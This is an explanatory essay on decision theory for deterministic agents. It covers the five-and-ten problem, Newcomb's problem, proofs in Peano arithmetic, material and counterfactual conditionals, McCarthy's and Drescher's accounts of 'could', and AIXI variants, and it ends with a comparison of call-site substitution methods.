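# Whether a Deterministic Agent's Unchosen Options Are Logically Inconsistent

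## Deterministic programs, formal theories and what "consistent" means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. The standard method is to list the actions, work out what would follow from each, and take the one with the best result. This method becomes puzzling when the agent is deterministic, meaning that its makeup and circumstances settle what it does. A complete enough description of such an agent implies which action it takes. On one view, assuming that it takes any other action contradicts the description, so the agent compares one real course of events with several impossible ones. Logicians, philosophers of free will, game theorists and people who write small programs to model choice have all run into this difficulty, and each group describes it in its own vocabulary. Much of the disagreement depends on a few terms from logic and the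 theory of computation, which are easiest to learn from a small case.

### A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, write this situation as two programs. In slightly different notation:

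```
def agent():
    return 10

def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5:  return 5
```

The world program runs the agent program and returns the agent's winnings in dollars. The one-line agent stands in for any program that takes no input and returns either 5 or 10. Demski and Garrabrant use a longer one that searches for proofs, and the body could also be a million lines of careful deliberation about the two bills.

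Compare a third program:

```
def payoff(action):
    if action == 10: return 10
    if action == 5:  return 5
```

This program takes an input and computes a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input, so we can evaluate both payoff(5) and payoff(10). Textbook optimization needs such a function because it goes through the inputs and picks the one with the highest output. The program world() takes no input, so there are no inputs to go through. It is a constant program that returns 10 every time with this agent inside it.

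Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, and because he sits outside it, he can treat the whole game as a function from button presses to pixels. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so her choice is itself a fact about that environment.

Vladimir Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, rejects the idea that the places where world() calls agent() are a hidden input. If each call is replaced with the agent's own code, the result is a single block of code with no input. A programmer can create an input by replacing a call with a variable, but has to decide where to do this, and the decision can matter a great deal.

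Nesov's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave alone a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Suppose the prediction comes from a separate program that always has the same output as the agent's. If the programmer cuts a slot only where the agent acts, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the prediction was. If the programmer also cuts a slot where the prediction happens and feeds both slots the same value, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. The same constant program therefore yields two functions that rank the actions in opposite orders. In the five-or-ten world, the right places to cut are obvious, so it is a good example to learn from but makes the method look slightly better than it is.

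### Determinism in programs and in physics

A program is deterministic when its code and input settle every step it takes. The idea goes back to the abstract computing machines that Alan Turing described in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, the current state of an "automatic machine" and the symbol it is scanning completely determine its next move. Turing contrasted these with "choice machines", whose next state depends on an outside operator's decision. Any choosing that the program agent() does consists of ordinary steps of the computation, with no outside operator, so it is not a choice machine despite being called an agent.

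Peter Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* describes algorithms in general the same way, with every step determinate and no coin tosses, outside sources of information or room for judgment. Smith adds that nothing in the idea of an algorithm guarantees that it ever stops. If a deterministic agent runs forever, agent() has no value and neither does world(). A constant program therefore has a single output only if it halts. An agent that deliberates for a set number of steps and then acts meets this condition.

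For physical laws, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* starts by loosely defining a deterministic world as one where, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go from then on. More precisely, a complete description of the world's state at one time, together with the laws, logically entails its state at all later times. A description of the solar system alone would not be enough, because light from a distant star can arrive and change what somebody does. The philosopher Jenann Ismael has argued that even a full description needs an extra clause saying that there is nothing else. In the five-or-ten world, the code of the two programs serves as both the state and the laws, so a complete description is easy to give.

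Determinism does not imply predictability, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent's action may follow from the facts even if nobody in the world, including the agent, can work it out beforehand. In 1820, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a vast intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the universe. According to the encyclopedia entry, no intelligence within a world remotely like ours could have enough computing power to do this.

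Fatalism is the view that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. The five-or-ten world is deterministic but not fatalistic, because its payoff depends on what the agent does. If we replaced the agent above with one that returns 5, world() would return 5.

### Theories, proofs and contradictions

The sharper definition of determinism relies on the phrase "logically entails", which logicians make exact using formal theories. 1000-Word Philosophy's introductory article *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) describes a theory as a set of axioms, or basic statements, from which one deduces things about some domain. For a theory to be *formal*, a mechanical procedure must also be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules of inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.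 A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A computer can check a proof and can also search for one.

The standard formal theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms about addition, multiplication and the step from one number to the next. It also has an axiom of induction for every property that its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA can also express statements about programs, because a program is a string of symbols, and we can encode both that string and the complete record of the program's run as numbers. The statement "agent() = 10" then becomes the arithmetic statement that some number encodes a finished run of the agent's program that returns 10.

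A theory *proves* a statement if there is a proof of it from the theory's axioms, and *refutes* it if there is a proof of its negation. If the theory does neither, it leaves the statement undecided. For the two programs above, PA proves "world() = 10", by a proof that follows the run line by line, and refutes "world() = 7". A theory may leave a statement undecided because it lacks relevant information. For example, a theory that includes the code of world() but treats agent() as a bare name, with no code behind it, leaves "world() = 10" undecided. But Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that every consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic in it leaves some statements undecided, and that adding further axioms never closes all the gaps. Whether a statement is undecided depends on the theory, since another theory can settle it by taking it as an axiom.

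A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. A statement S is *inconsistent with* a theory if adding S to the axioms makes a contradiction provable. This happens exactly when the theory refutes S, meaning that it proves not-S. If the theory plus S yields a contradiction, then the theory alone proves not-S, by reductio ad absurdum. Conversely, if the theory proves not-S, then adding S yields a contradiction. A false statement can therefore be consistent with a theory that is too weak to refute it.

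A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

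A program that searches all the proofs of PA for a contradiction never finds one and never halts, yet the enlarged theory proves that it halts. A consistent extension of PA cannot be wrong in this way about the output of a program that does halt, because PA proves the actual output and the extension therefore refutes any other. To trust a theory's claims about programs that may not halt, we need the theory to be sound as well as consistent, at least for statements of the form "there is a finished run with such-and-such a result".

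Logicians worry about inconsistency because in classical logic it never stays local. Let A be "the agent takes the ten" and let B be "the agent gets a million dollars". Suppose that a theory proves both A and not-A. Then:

1. A.
2. A or B. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement needs only one true side.)
3. B. (This follows from line 2 and not-A, which rules out the other side.)

The derivation works for any statement B, so the theory proves every statement. This is the principle of explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, though it is now usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis.

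Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. The Cologne School of the late fifteenth century rejected the third, and logicians today call any logic without explosion paraconsistent. Such a logic is somewhat plausible as a description of how people reason. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons orbited without radiating energy, but Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, required them to radiate. Physicists did not infer every possible claim about electrons from this contradiction. PA, however, uses classical logic, so adding a statement that PA refutes makes every claim about what the agent wins provable, along with its negation.

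### Two kinds of "if"

Comparing options takes statements of the form "if the agent takes the five, it gets so much". The simplest "if" in logic is the material conditional, which means "not P, or Q". Its truth depends only on the truth of its two parts:

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

When the agent takes the ten, as in the program above, both parts of "if the agent takes the five, it gets a million dollars" are false. By the last row, the conditional is true, even though the world program contains no million. The conditional rules out only the case where the agent takes the five and doesn't get a million, and that case doesn't occur because the agent doesn't take the five. "If the agent takes the five, it gets nothing" is true for the same reason. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets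 a million" is false, by the second row. So the payoff affects the truth of a material conditional only when the conditional is about the action the agent takes. A conditional about the other action is true whatever the payoff, and logicians call it *vacuously* true.

Vacuous truth is milder than explosion because it needs only a false "if" part, not a contradiction, but the two are closely related. A theory proves "if P then Q" exactly when the theory with P added proves Q. If the theory refutes P, adding P makes it inconsistent, so the original theory proves every conditional that begins with P, including the one about the million. This is a hazard for an agent that chooses by looking for proofs of such conditionals. Demski and Garrabrant trace the hazard to Löb's theorem, a result about statements that concern their own provability.

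People who talk about choices normally mean something else by "if". Given that the agent took the ten, "if it had taken the five, it would have got five dollars" sounds true, and "if it had taken the five, it would have got a million" sounds false. Both parts of each statement, which is called a counterfactual, are false, since the agent took the ten and got ten dollars. A truth table has only one entry for that combination, so no table can make one statement true and the other false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) makes the same point with the singer Janis Joplin. If she were alive today, she would metabolize food, but it is false that she would drive a Mercedes-Benz, given what she thought of consumerism.

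Another difference is that a true material conditional stays true whatever conditions one adds to its "if" part, while a true counterfactual may not, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman noticed. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true, even though the match would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen.

The best-known account of counterfactuals uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the analysis that Robert Stalnaker published in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973, "if P had been true, Q would have been true" holds when Q is true in the worlds that make P true and otherwise most resemble the actual one. Stalnaker assumed that there is at most one such world, while Lewis allowed ties and endless sequences of ever more similar worlds.

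The analysis gives the expected answers for the two bills. In the closest world where the agent takes the five, the payout rules are presumably the same as here, so the agent gets five dollars. But this requires a possible world in which the agent takes the five, and no possible world makes a statement and its negation both true. Few would doubt that there is a possible world where a person takes the five, but it is much less clear what a world would have to be like for a program whose entire code is "return 10" to return 5.

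## The argument that only one action is consistent

A program that returns 10 cannot also return 5, which hardly seems to need an argument. But the reasoning behind this has several premises, each of which can fail, and people who accept all of them still disagree about what follows. The premises are:

1. The agent's program takes no input, and its code settles every step of its run.
2. The program halts and returns some action *a*.
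3. The theory includes the program's complete code.
4. The theory can follow any finished run step by step, and can prove that a program without input has at most one output.

The theory therefore proves "agent() = *a*" and refutes "agent() = *b*" for every other action *b*, so each statement "agent() = *b*" is inconsistent with the theory.

Here is a three-line agent for the five-or-ten world that does a little deliberating:

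```
def agent():
    if 10 > 5: return 10
    return 5
```

PA handles it as follows:

1. 10 > 5. (This is arithmetic.)
2. If 10 > 5, the program returns 10. (This is what its code does.)
3. agent() = 10. (This follows from lines 1 and 2.)
4. The program has at most one output. (Any two runs start in the same state, and if they match after n steps they match after n + 1, so by induction they always match.)
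5. 10 is not 5.
6. agent() is not 5. (This follows from lines 3, 4 and 5.)

A proof about a million-line agent is longer but takes no more ingenuity, because the record of a finished run can always serve as its core. PA refutes the claim that the agent returns 5 just as it refutes the claim that it returns 7, even though only "return 5" appears in the agent's code.

### False, refutable and refuted

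Someone who calls the five-dollar option "inconsistent" may have any of three claims in mind:

- The statement "agent() = 5" is false.
- The theory can refute it.
- The agent has refuted it, meaning that before acting it has worked out that it will not take the five.

The program alone determines whether the statement is false. The program and the theory together determine whether the theory can refute it, regardless of whether anyone writes down the proof. Whether the agent has refuted it depends on what happens during the agent's run.

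The argument shows that the statement is false and that PA can refute it, but not that the agent has refuted it. The three-line agent compares two numbers and stops, without forming a statement about its own output.

This gap remains even if the agent has full knowledge of its own code. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that has the source code of both itself and the world. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements like "if I take this action, I get that payoff", and takes the action with the highest payoff it finds. The discussion under the post explains that to predict its own choice, the agent would first have to rule out finding a proof of a higher payoff. That amounts to assuming that its theory is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

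In other cases the agent does refute an option before acting. Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box. A perfect predictor puts a million dollars in this box only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box after seeing the money. An agent that sees the million and trusts the setup can immediately infer that it will take only that box, without a long proof or knowledge of its own source code.

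### What happens without each premise

If the program never halts, the agent takes neither bill, so "agent() = 5" and "agent() = 10" are both false. If the program is a plain endless loop, PA proves that it never halts and so refutes both statements, which leaves no consistent action.

Some other programs also run forever, but PA cannot prove that they do. One such agent searches PA's proofs for a contradiction and returns 5 if it finds one, which never happens. PA cannot refute "agent() = 5", because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. The statement "agent() = 5" is therefore false but consistent with PA.

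The same gap can exist for an agent that does act, if it can use a halting oracle. This is an imaginary device that determines in one step whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. It can also determine whether PA proves a given statement, because a program that searches for a proof halts exactly when a proof exists.

Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, give an example with such an oracle. An agent who is offered chocolate says yes if PA proves "if I say yes, I get chocolate", and otherwise says no. In one version of the offer, the agent gets chocolate only by saying no, so "if I say yes, I get chocolate" is equivalent to "I do not say yes". If PA proved that sentence, the agent would say yes. PA would also prove that the agent says yes, since the proof can be checked within PA, and so PA would be inconsistent.

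Assuming that PA is consistent, then, there is no such proof, and the agent says no and gets its chocolate. "The agent says yes" is false, but PA cannot refute it. A stronger theory that has PA's consistency as an axiom can. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev gives an agent an oracle deliberately, to put determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if fixing its program's output wherever that program runs.)

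The argument can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that the theory leaves out information the agent's action depends on. Suppose the agent takes the ten if a message tells it to, and otherwise takes the five. A theory that includes the agent's code but not the message is consistent with either action, and adding the message rules one of them out. The same is true of a coin flip's result if the action depends on it.

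Computers usually produce "random" numbers by calculating them from a starting value called a seed. If the description includes the seed, it is complete and the argument applies in full. If physics involves genuine chance, even a complete description may determine only the probabilities, so that both actions are consistent with it. But a similar argument applies to the probabilities. An agent whose program and surroundings give it a 90% chance of taking the ten cannot also have a 50% chance of taking it.

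Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, tells agents to ask what would follow if their decision procedure had a different output. For a fixed procedure, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) recommends that the agent leave out which procedure it follows and suppose only "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Some possible agents choose A, so this supposition is consistent unless the agent also holds its procedure fixed.

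However, leaving out the agent's code does not always make its unchosen options consistent. As Leong points out, knowing that an agent maximizes its payoff is enough to determine what it does, as long as no two options tie for best. In the five-or-ten world, the statement "this agent always takes the more valuable bill" rules out taking the five.

### Randomness as a remedy

If leaving something to chance keeps every action consistent, we could give the agent a tiny probability of acting at random, and then compare what happens in the rare cases when it does. The discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* includes this proposal, along with the objection that all the copies of an agent would have to randomize together.

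Newcomb's problem illustrates the objection. If the prediction and the action come from separate runs of the agent's program that slip independently, taking both boxes looks better, as it did when the programmer cut a slot only where the agent acts. If the runs slip together, taking one box looks better. Random slips make both actions consistent, but they don't determine what else should vary with the action, which the ranking depends on.

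The usual formula for the probability of a payoff given an action also fails if the agent is certain that it will not take the five. The formula divides the probability that the payoff and the action both occur by the probability of the action, and here both probabilities are zero. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) raise this as an obstacle for any agent that tries to maximize its expected payoff by conditioning on what its own program returns.

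### Weak theories and long proofs

PA is much stronger than the argument requires. Only a very weak theory fails to settle the output of every program that halts. Even Robinson arithmetic, which has basic axioms for addition and multiplication but no induction, settles it if the statement about the output is suitably phrased.

But a theory weaker than PA can be useful if it lacks the right axioms. For the three-line agent, one such theory covers "if", "return" and which numbers are equal, but has no axioms about the symbol ">". It cannot prove or disprove that 10 > 5, so taking either bill is consistent with it. The world program uses only equality, so the theory still proves that the agent gets $5 if it takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. Because the theory is too weak to rule out either bill, it does not prove that taking the five brings a million, and it can be used to rank the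 bills correctly.

It is hard to choose where to put the gap. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might run an equivalent program that doesn't use the symbol ">". The same theory could then determine the prediction without determining the action, so the agent would again treat the contents of the box as unrelated to its choice. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* argues more generally that anyone who can find every instance of the agent in the world, in order to make them all equally opaque, has already solved the problem.

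A refutation can also exist but be too long for anybody to find. Suppose an agent takes the ten if the digit of pi in position 10^30 is even, and the five if it is odd. PA refutes one of these options, but nobody knows a practical way to work out which. When a program is slow, there can still be a short refutation of the option it doesn't take. If an agent counts to 10^30 and then takes the ten, no computer would last long enough to finish the run, but a short proof by induction shows that the agent takes the ten.

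*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), a proposal for building an agent out of separate reasoning modules, includes a "Simulator" with a limit of this kind. It runs an input-free program for a set number of steps, and either proves what the program returns or leaves the answer unknown. Such a module might rule out an option only after an upgrade, even though the option itself has not changed. The argument has no premise about time or memory, so we cannot use it to determine which options a limited reasoner will have ruled out.

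### What people have concluded from the argument

Soares and Fallenstein treat the argument as a reason to look for a new theory. A deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so they ask what "would happen" if it selected another. They grant that this question seems ill-defined at first glance, but any decision procedure inside its own environment has to answer it. They conclude that decision theory needs an account of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is logically impossible. They admit that a satisfactory general account may not exist.

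Slepnev is much more optimistic. He agrees that it is "obviously logically contradictory" for the agent to return anything but its actual output. Yet his proof-searching agent "imagines" several answers, "chooses" the best, and never "notices" that the others are impossible (the scare quotes are his). He considers this a workable concept of "could" and hopes that similar results will eventually make separate theories of counterfactuals unnecessary.

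His result covers only an agent's own possible actions. He warns that if agent A reasons about agent B in the same way, it "will fail miserably". He does not explain why, but the reason may be that A can work out what B does. A would then have proved that B does not take its other options, so every statement about what follows from them would be vacuously true.

Nesov takes a similar view in *Controlling Constant Programs*. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem can prove "if I take both boxes, the world program returns 1,000", even though that result contradicts the program's code. The agent cannot tell which of its conditionals have a false "if" part, so these impossible outcomes look to it like consistent descriptions of possible worlds. Nesov concludes that a decision problem does not need to specify alternative worlds or how good they would be. The agent can care only about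 the actual world, and the alternatives come from its reasoning about that world.

Leong takes the argument more literally, holding that if an agent and its environment are described "down to the atom", the agent can implement only one decision. *Reference Post: Trivial Decision Problem* (2020), also by Leong, calls a problem trivial when the agent has a single option, since the natural answer to "What should we do?" is then "the only thing we can". Leong proposes changing the problem by erasing information about the agent until several actions are consistent with what remains.

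One commenter on the 2019 post objected to calling such problems trivial, and described a perfect predictor that serves people only meals it predicts they will eat. A diner who is served a horrible pudding can infer that they will eat it, but a diner who would refuse horrible puddings is never served one. How the diner would respond to the pudding therefore matters, even if refusing it is inconsistent with having been served it.

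Leong replied that if inconsistent actions are allowed, we need a way to tell which of them count as options. The commenter proposed counting the actions that the agent's procedure considers. Leong objected that some agents take shortcuts instead of going through a list, and that we may want to criticize an agent for overlooking an option.

Leong is right that the argument itself provides no such test, since PA refutes both "agent() = 5" and "agent() = 7". But the two sides disagree about what a decision problem is, and both can accept the whole proof.

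### Why truth alone cannot rank the options

A material conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false, so every material conditional that supposes an untaken action is true. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev remarks that once an agent in a deterministic universe has chosen an action, it is true that a different choice would have caused Santa to appear. He adds that such silly statements are also provable if the universe is computable. His wording, "would have caused", is stronger than the logic supports, because the point holds only for the material conditional.

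Ranking options requires one payoff for each. The true material conditionals give exactly one payoff for the action the agent takes, but for any other action they give every payoff at once, including $5, nothing and a million dollars.

Trying to rank actions by these conditionals anyway can produce an outright contradiction. In the discussion under Slepnev's 2010 post, one commenter proposed a set of axioms that included a rule for maximizing the payoff. Applied to the two bills, the rule is: if "taking X pays *u*" and "taking Y pays *v*" are both true, and *u* is more than *v*, then the agent does not take Y. Here "taking X pays *u*" is a material conditional. Another commenter showed what goes wrong:

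1. Taking the ten pays $10, and taking the five pays $5.
2. The agent does not take the five. (This follows from line 1 and the rule.)
3. Taking the five pays $1,000. (This is vacuously true, by line 2.)
4. The agent does not take the ten. (This follows from lines 1 and 3 and the rule.)

The agent must take one of the bills, so the axioms contradict each other. It is a mistake to apply the rule to every true conditional, even though the rule sounds like a definition of maximizing a payoff.

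Rewarding an adviser for telling the truth does not help either. Another comment under the same post describes a world that gives the agent 1,000 if it takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. A malicious adviser assigns 99% probability to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent believes this, takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. Grading the adviser on accuracy would never reveal an error, even if the agent kept getting 5 instead of 1,000.

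Requiring proof instead of truth also fails if the theory can already refute the untaken actions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that evaluates another program's options in a world where the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn for a proof in PA that the action leads to that outcome. The program under evaluation always returns Low. PA therefore refutes "the program returns Med", and so proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it finds this valid proof and recommends Med.

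## How a program can loop over actions without contradiction

Ordinary software ranks actions that it will not take all the time, without running into any contradiction. A chess program is the standard example. Stripped down to one move of look-ahead, it does this:

```
def choose(position):
    best_move, best_score = None, -infinity
    for move in legal_moves(position):
        outcome = result(position, move)
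        score = evaluate(outcome)
        if score > best_score:
            best_move, best_score = move, score
    return best_move
```

Suppose the position allows a pawn move, a knight move and a queen move. The loop starts with the pawn. The function result() returns the board as it would stand after the pawn move, and evaluate() gives that board a score of, say, 0.2. This beats minus infinity, so the program stores the pawn move as the best so far. The knight move scores 1.5 and replaces it. The queen move loses the queen and scores −8, so the program keeps the knight move and returns it.

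When the loop reaches the queen move, it computes result(position, queen move). The rules of chess give this function a value for every legal move, no matter who is playing or what they go on to do. The resulting equation is true, and not vacuously, because it has no "if" part that could be false. An equation giving some other board would be false. Given the program's code and the position, PA refutes "choose(position) = queen move", but no line of the loop asserts that statement.

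The premise about the agent's code fails here because the model contains a board and the rules of chess, neither of which includes choose(). The model takes the move as an input, so it is consistent with any legal move.

A real chess program looks several moves ahead, so it must also consider its own later moves. Drew McDermott answered an objection along these lines in the mailing list AIList Digest (1988). A player can treat later moves as parts of a plan that begins now, or can predict them as if another agent would make them. In both cases the current move remains open.

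McDermott also described what goes wrong when an agent predicts its current decision instead of making it. A robot sees a second robot standing next to a bomb. The second robot knows about bombs and has plenty of time to leave, so the first robot correctly infers that it doesn't need to do anything itself. Later the first robot finds itself next to a bomb and reasons that, since it knows about bombs and has plenty of time, it again doesn't need to do anything. This prediction relied on the robot deciding to leave, which it then failed to do. McDermott concluded that an agent has to exempt its own current decision from its causal model.

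### What "could" means for such a program

Several writers have used loops like this to explain what people mean by "I could have done otherwise". John McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005) gives a version in formal logic. The term Result(e, s) stands for the situation that event e would produce in situation s. The theory of Result does not settle which event occurs, so McCarthy calls it nondeterministic. In his example, greedy John can do A1 and end up with $2 million, or do A2 and end up with $1 million.

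We can make the theory deterministic by adding a formula under which a person does whichever action leads to the situation they prefer. "John does A1" then follows. Result(A2, S0) keeps its value, and John still has $1 million in that situation. A contradiction would arise only if we also added "John does A2", because the next situation would then have to be two different situations.

McCarthy claims that this captures the most basic feature of human free will. Whether an agent has this kind of free will depends on what happens inside it. The usual tic-tac-toe program has it because it compares the consequences of its moves, but a program that looks up the same moves in a table does not. A critic can reply that if two programs always behave identically, it is odd to credit only one of them with alternatives.

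An earlier paper, *Free Will – Even for Robots* by McCarthy (2000), defines "can" in a way that avoids this objection. Suppose we disconnect one part's output wires in a deterministic machine made of connected parts, and treat the loose ends as inputs. The part *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those wires would do so.

In McCarthy's example, a counter starts at 0 and adds up the signals it receives. Part 1 sends it a 2, so the counter goes to 2 and never drops below that. Part 1 can put the counter at 1, because sending a 1 would do it, but it won't send a 1. Part 3 is also wired to the counter, but it cannot put the counter at 1, because part 1's signal takes the counter past 1 whatever part 3 adds.

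Under this definition, what a part can do depends on its place in the machine and not on its internal structure, so the two tic-tac-toe programs can make the same moves. It also depends on where we cut the connection between the part and the rest of the machine. If we cut a person's connection to the world at the joints, the person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint motions would achieve it. If we cut at the nerves leading to the muscles, the person can't jump over a building but can ride a unicycle, even without having learned how. McCarthy notes that narrower and narrower cuts might lead to a notion of "can" under which people can do only what they actually do, which he calls superfluous. Holding the agent's whole program fixed gives us this same notion.

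*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from programs that make plans. Such a program keeps a growing list of states it has labeled reachable. It has to label its own actions reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search, and it labels another state reachable when some chain of actions leads there. On this account, the feeling that "I could do it" is what such a label feels like from the inside. In full, it means "I could reach this state by taking this action, if I wanted", so "I could jump off the cliff" can be true even if it is physically impossible that I will.

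One commenter objected that one could equally say Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if Mars were different. Yudkowsky's account distinguishes the two cases, because a person's brain compares actions and the comparison determines what the person does, while nothing in Mars compares the places it might go. But the objection still has some force, because it raises the question of what else would be different if the person wanted something else. Philosophers call accounts of this kind conditional analyses of ability, and Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) defend one under more than one theory of what would be different.

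The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the same discussion that a person's mental algorithm may never list many of the things they could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. McCarthy's 2000 definition handles such actions better because it is based on what an agent's outputs would achieve, whether or not the agent has thought of them.

*Possibility and Could-ness* also claims that nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. This is too strong, because the table-lookup program does that. The claim is more plausible when applied to the whole process of producing a good player, since somebody had to compare moves to fill in the table.

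Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) defines choice as a mechanical process in which an agent examines claims about what would be the case if it took different actions, then selects an action according to its preferences. Drescher compares the agent to a motor in a passage quoted in Clark's (2006) review of the book. We still say that a motor exerted force when the outcome was predetermined, and we should likewise say that the agent made a choice.

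In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher imagines an agent in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The agent works out what would happen if it walked towards the cliff, and this reasoning ensures that it doesn't.

A critic can reply that the definition relies on the phrase "what would be the case", and Drescher admits in the talk that he has no formal theory of it. In chess, the function result() gives the phrase a clear meaning. But the simulated world contains the agent, so it does not come with such a function.

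### AIXI, an agent outside every world it considers

AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes the chess program's arrangement to its limit. At each step it outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It does not know what world it is in, so it considers every computable one. It gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and eliminates those that conflict with what it has seen. When one step is left, it scores each action *a* like this:

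```
value(a) = sum over percepts e of  P(e | history; a) * reward(e)
```

When more steps remain, AIXI also counts later rewards and assumes that it will choose the best action each time. The semicolon indicates that AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts *given* actions and assign no probability to the actions themselves. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the model as free of internal contradictions by construction.

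The same paper calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm, and no computer could run it exactly. AIXI cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. It therefore never has to suppose that its own code returns something other than what it returns. The drawback is that it cannot represent the fact that a real agent's computations happen inside the world and obey its laws.

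*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which uses a single distribution to predict both actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the history and looks at which percepts the distribution then predicts. Every finite history has a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But the agent also treats the action as evidence about the world. Hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, so the agent's beliefs about its world depend on which action it is evaluating.

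Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent the agent from learning even in a simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number as its reward. Whatever actions AIXI takes in this world, the probability that its original mixture gives to the correct rewards never falls below some fixed positive number. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which that probability approaches zero and the agent's prediction of the next reward never converges to the correct value.

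The theorem applies only to action sequences that an adversary picks and no program can generate. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence when it chooses its own actions, so it may still do well in reasonable worlds. The original distribution leaves some probability unassigned to allow for histories that stop. Rescaling it so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 partly fixes the problem, because the agent then learns every deterministic world that keeps producing percepts. Whether this extends to worlds that involve chance is an open problem.

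Predicting its own actions also doesn't put joint AIXI inside its model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that joint AIXI probably isn't lower semicomputable, meaning no program can approximate it from below. All of its hypotheses are lower semicomputable, so possibly none of them describes the history it generates.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an earlier variant whose hypotheses have access to a special oracle. The oracle puts the agent and the worlds it considers at the same level of computability, so one of the agent's hypotheses can correctly describe a world that contains the agent. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power.

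### Replacing one call or both

For a small program inside a small world, the obvious approach is to build the missing function by hand. Here is Newcomb's problem in the form that Nesov borrows from Slepnev, in slightly different notation. The agent returns 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both:

```
def world():
    closed = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
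    return closed + extra
```

This program runs the agent in two places, or call sites. The first call gives the prediction and the second gives the action. To compare options, we replace calls with a variable and try both values.

Replacing both calls makes the prediction change with the action, and replacing only the second leaves the prediction where it was. As noted earlier, the two methods rank the actions in opposite orders:

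| What happens to the prediction | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| It changes with the action | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| It stays at "one box" | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| It stays at "both boxes" | 0 | 1,000 |

None of these numbers involves a contradiction. Each replacement produces a new program that takes an action as input instead of running the agent at the replaced site. We can evaluate this program for either action, just as we can evaluate result() in chess. A contradiction appears only if we claim that the new program, given an action the agent does not take, describes the original world.

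However, the table can show $1,001,000 only if an input-free deterministic program returns 1 on one line and 2 on the next, which no such program can do. Replacing both calls also gives a payoff for an action the agent never takes, but it keeps the two calls equal.

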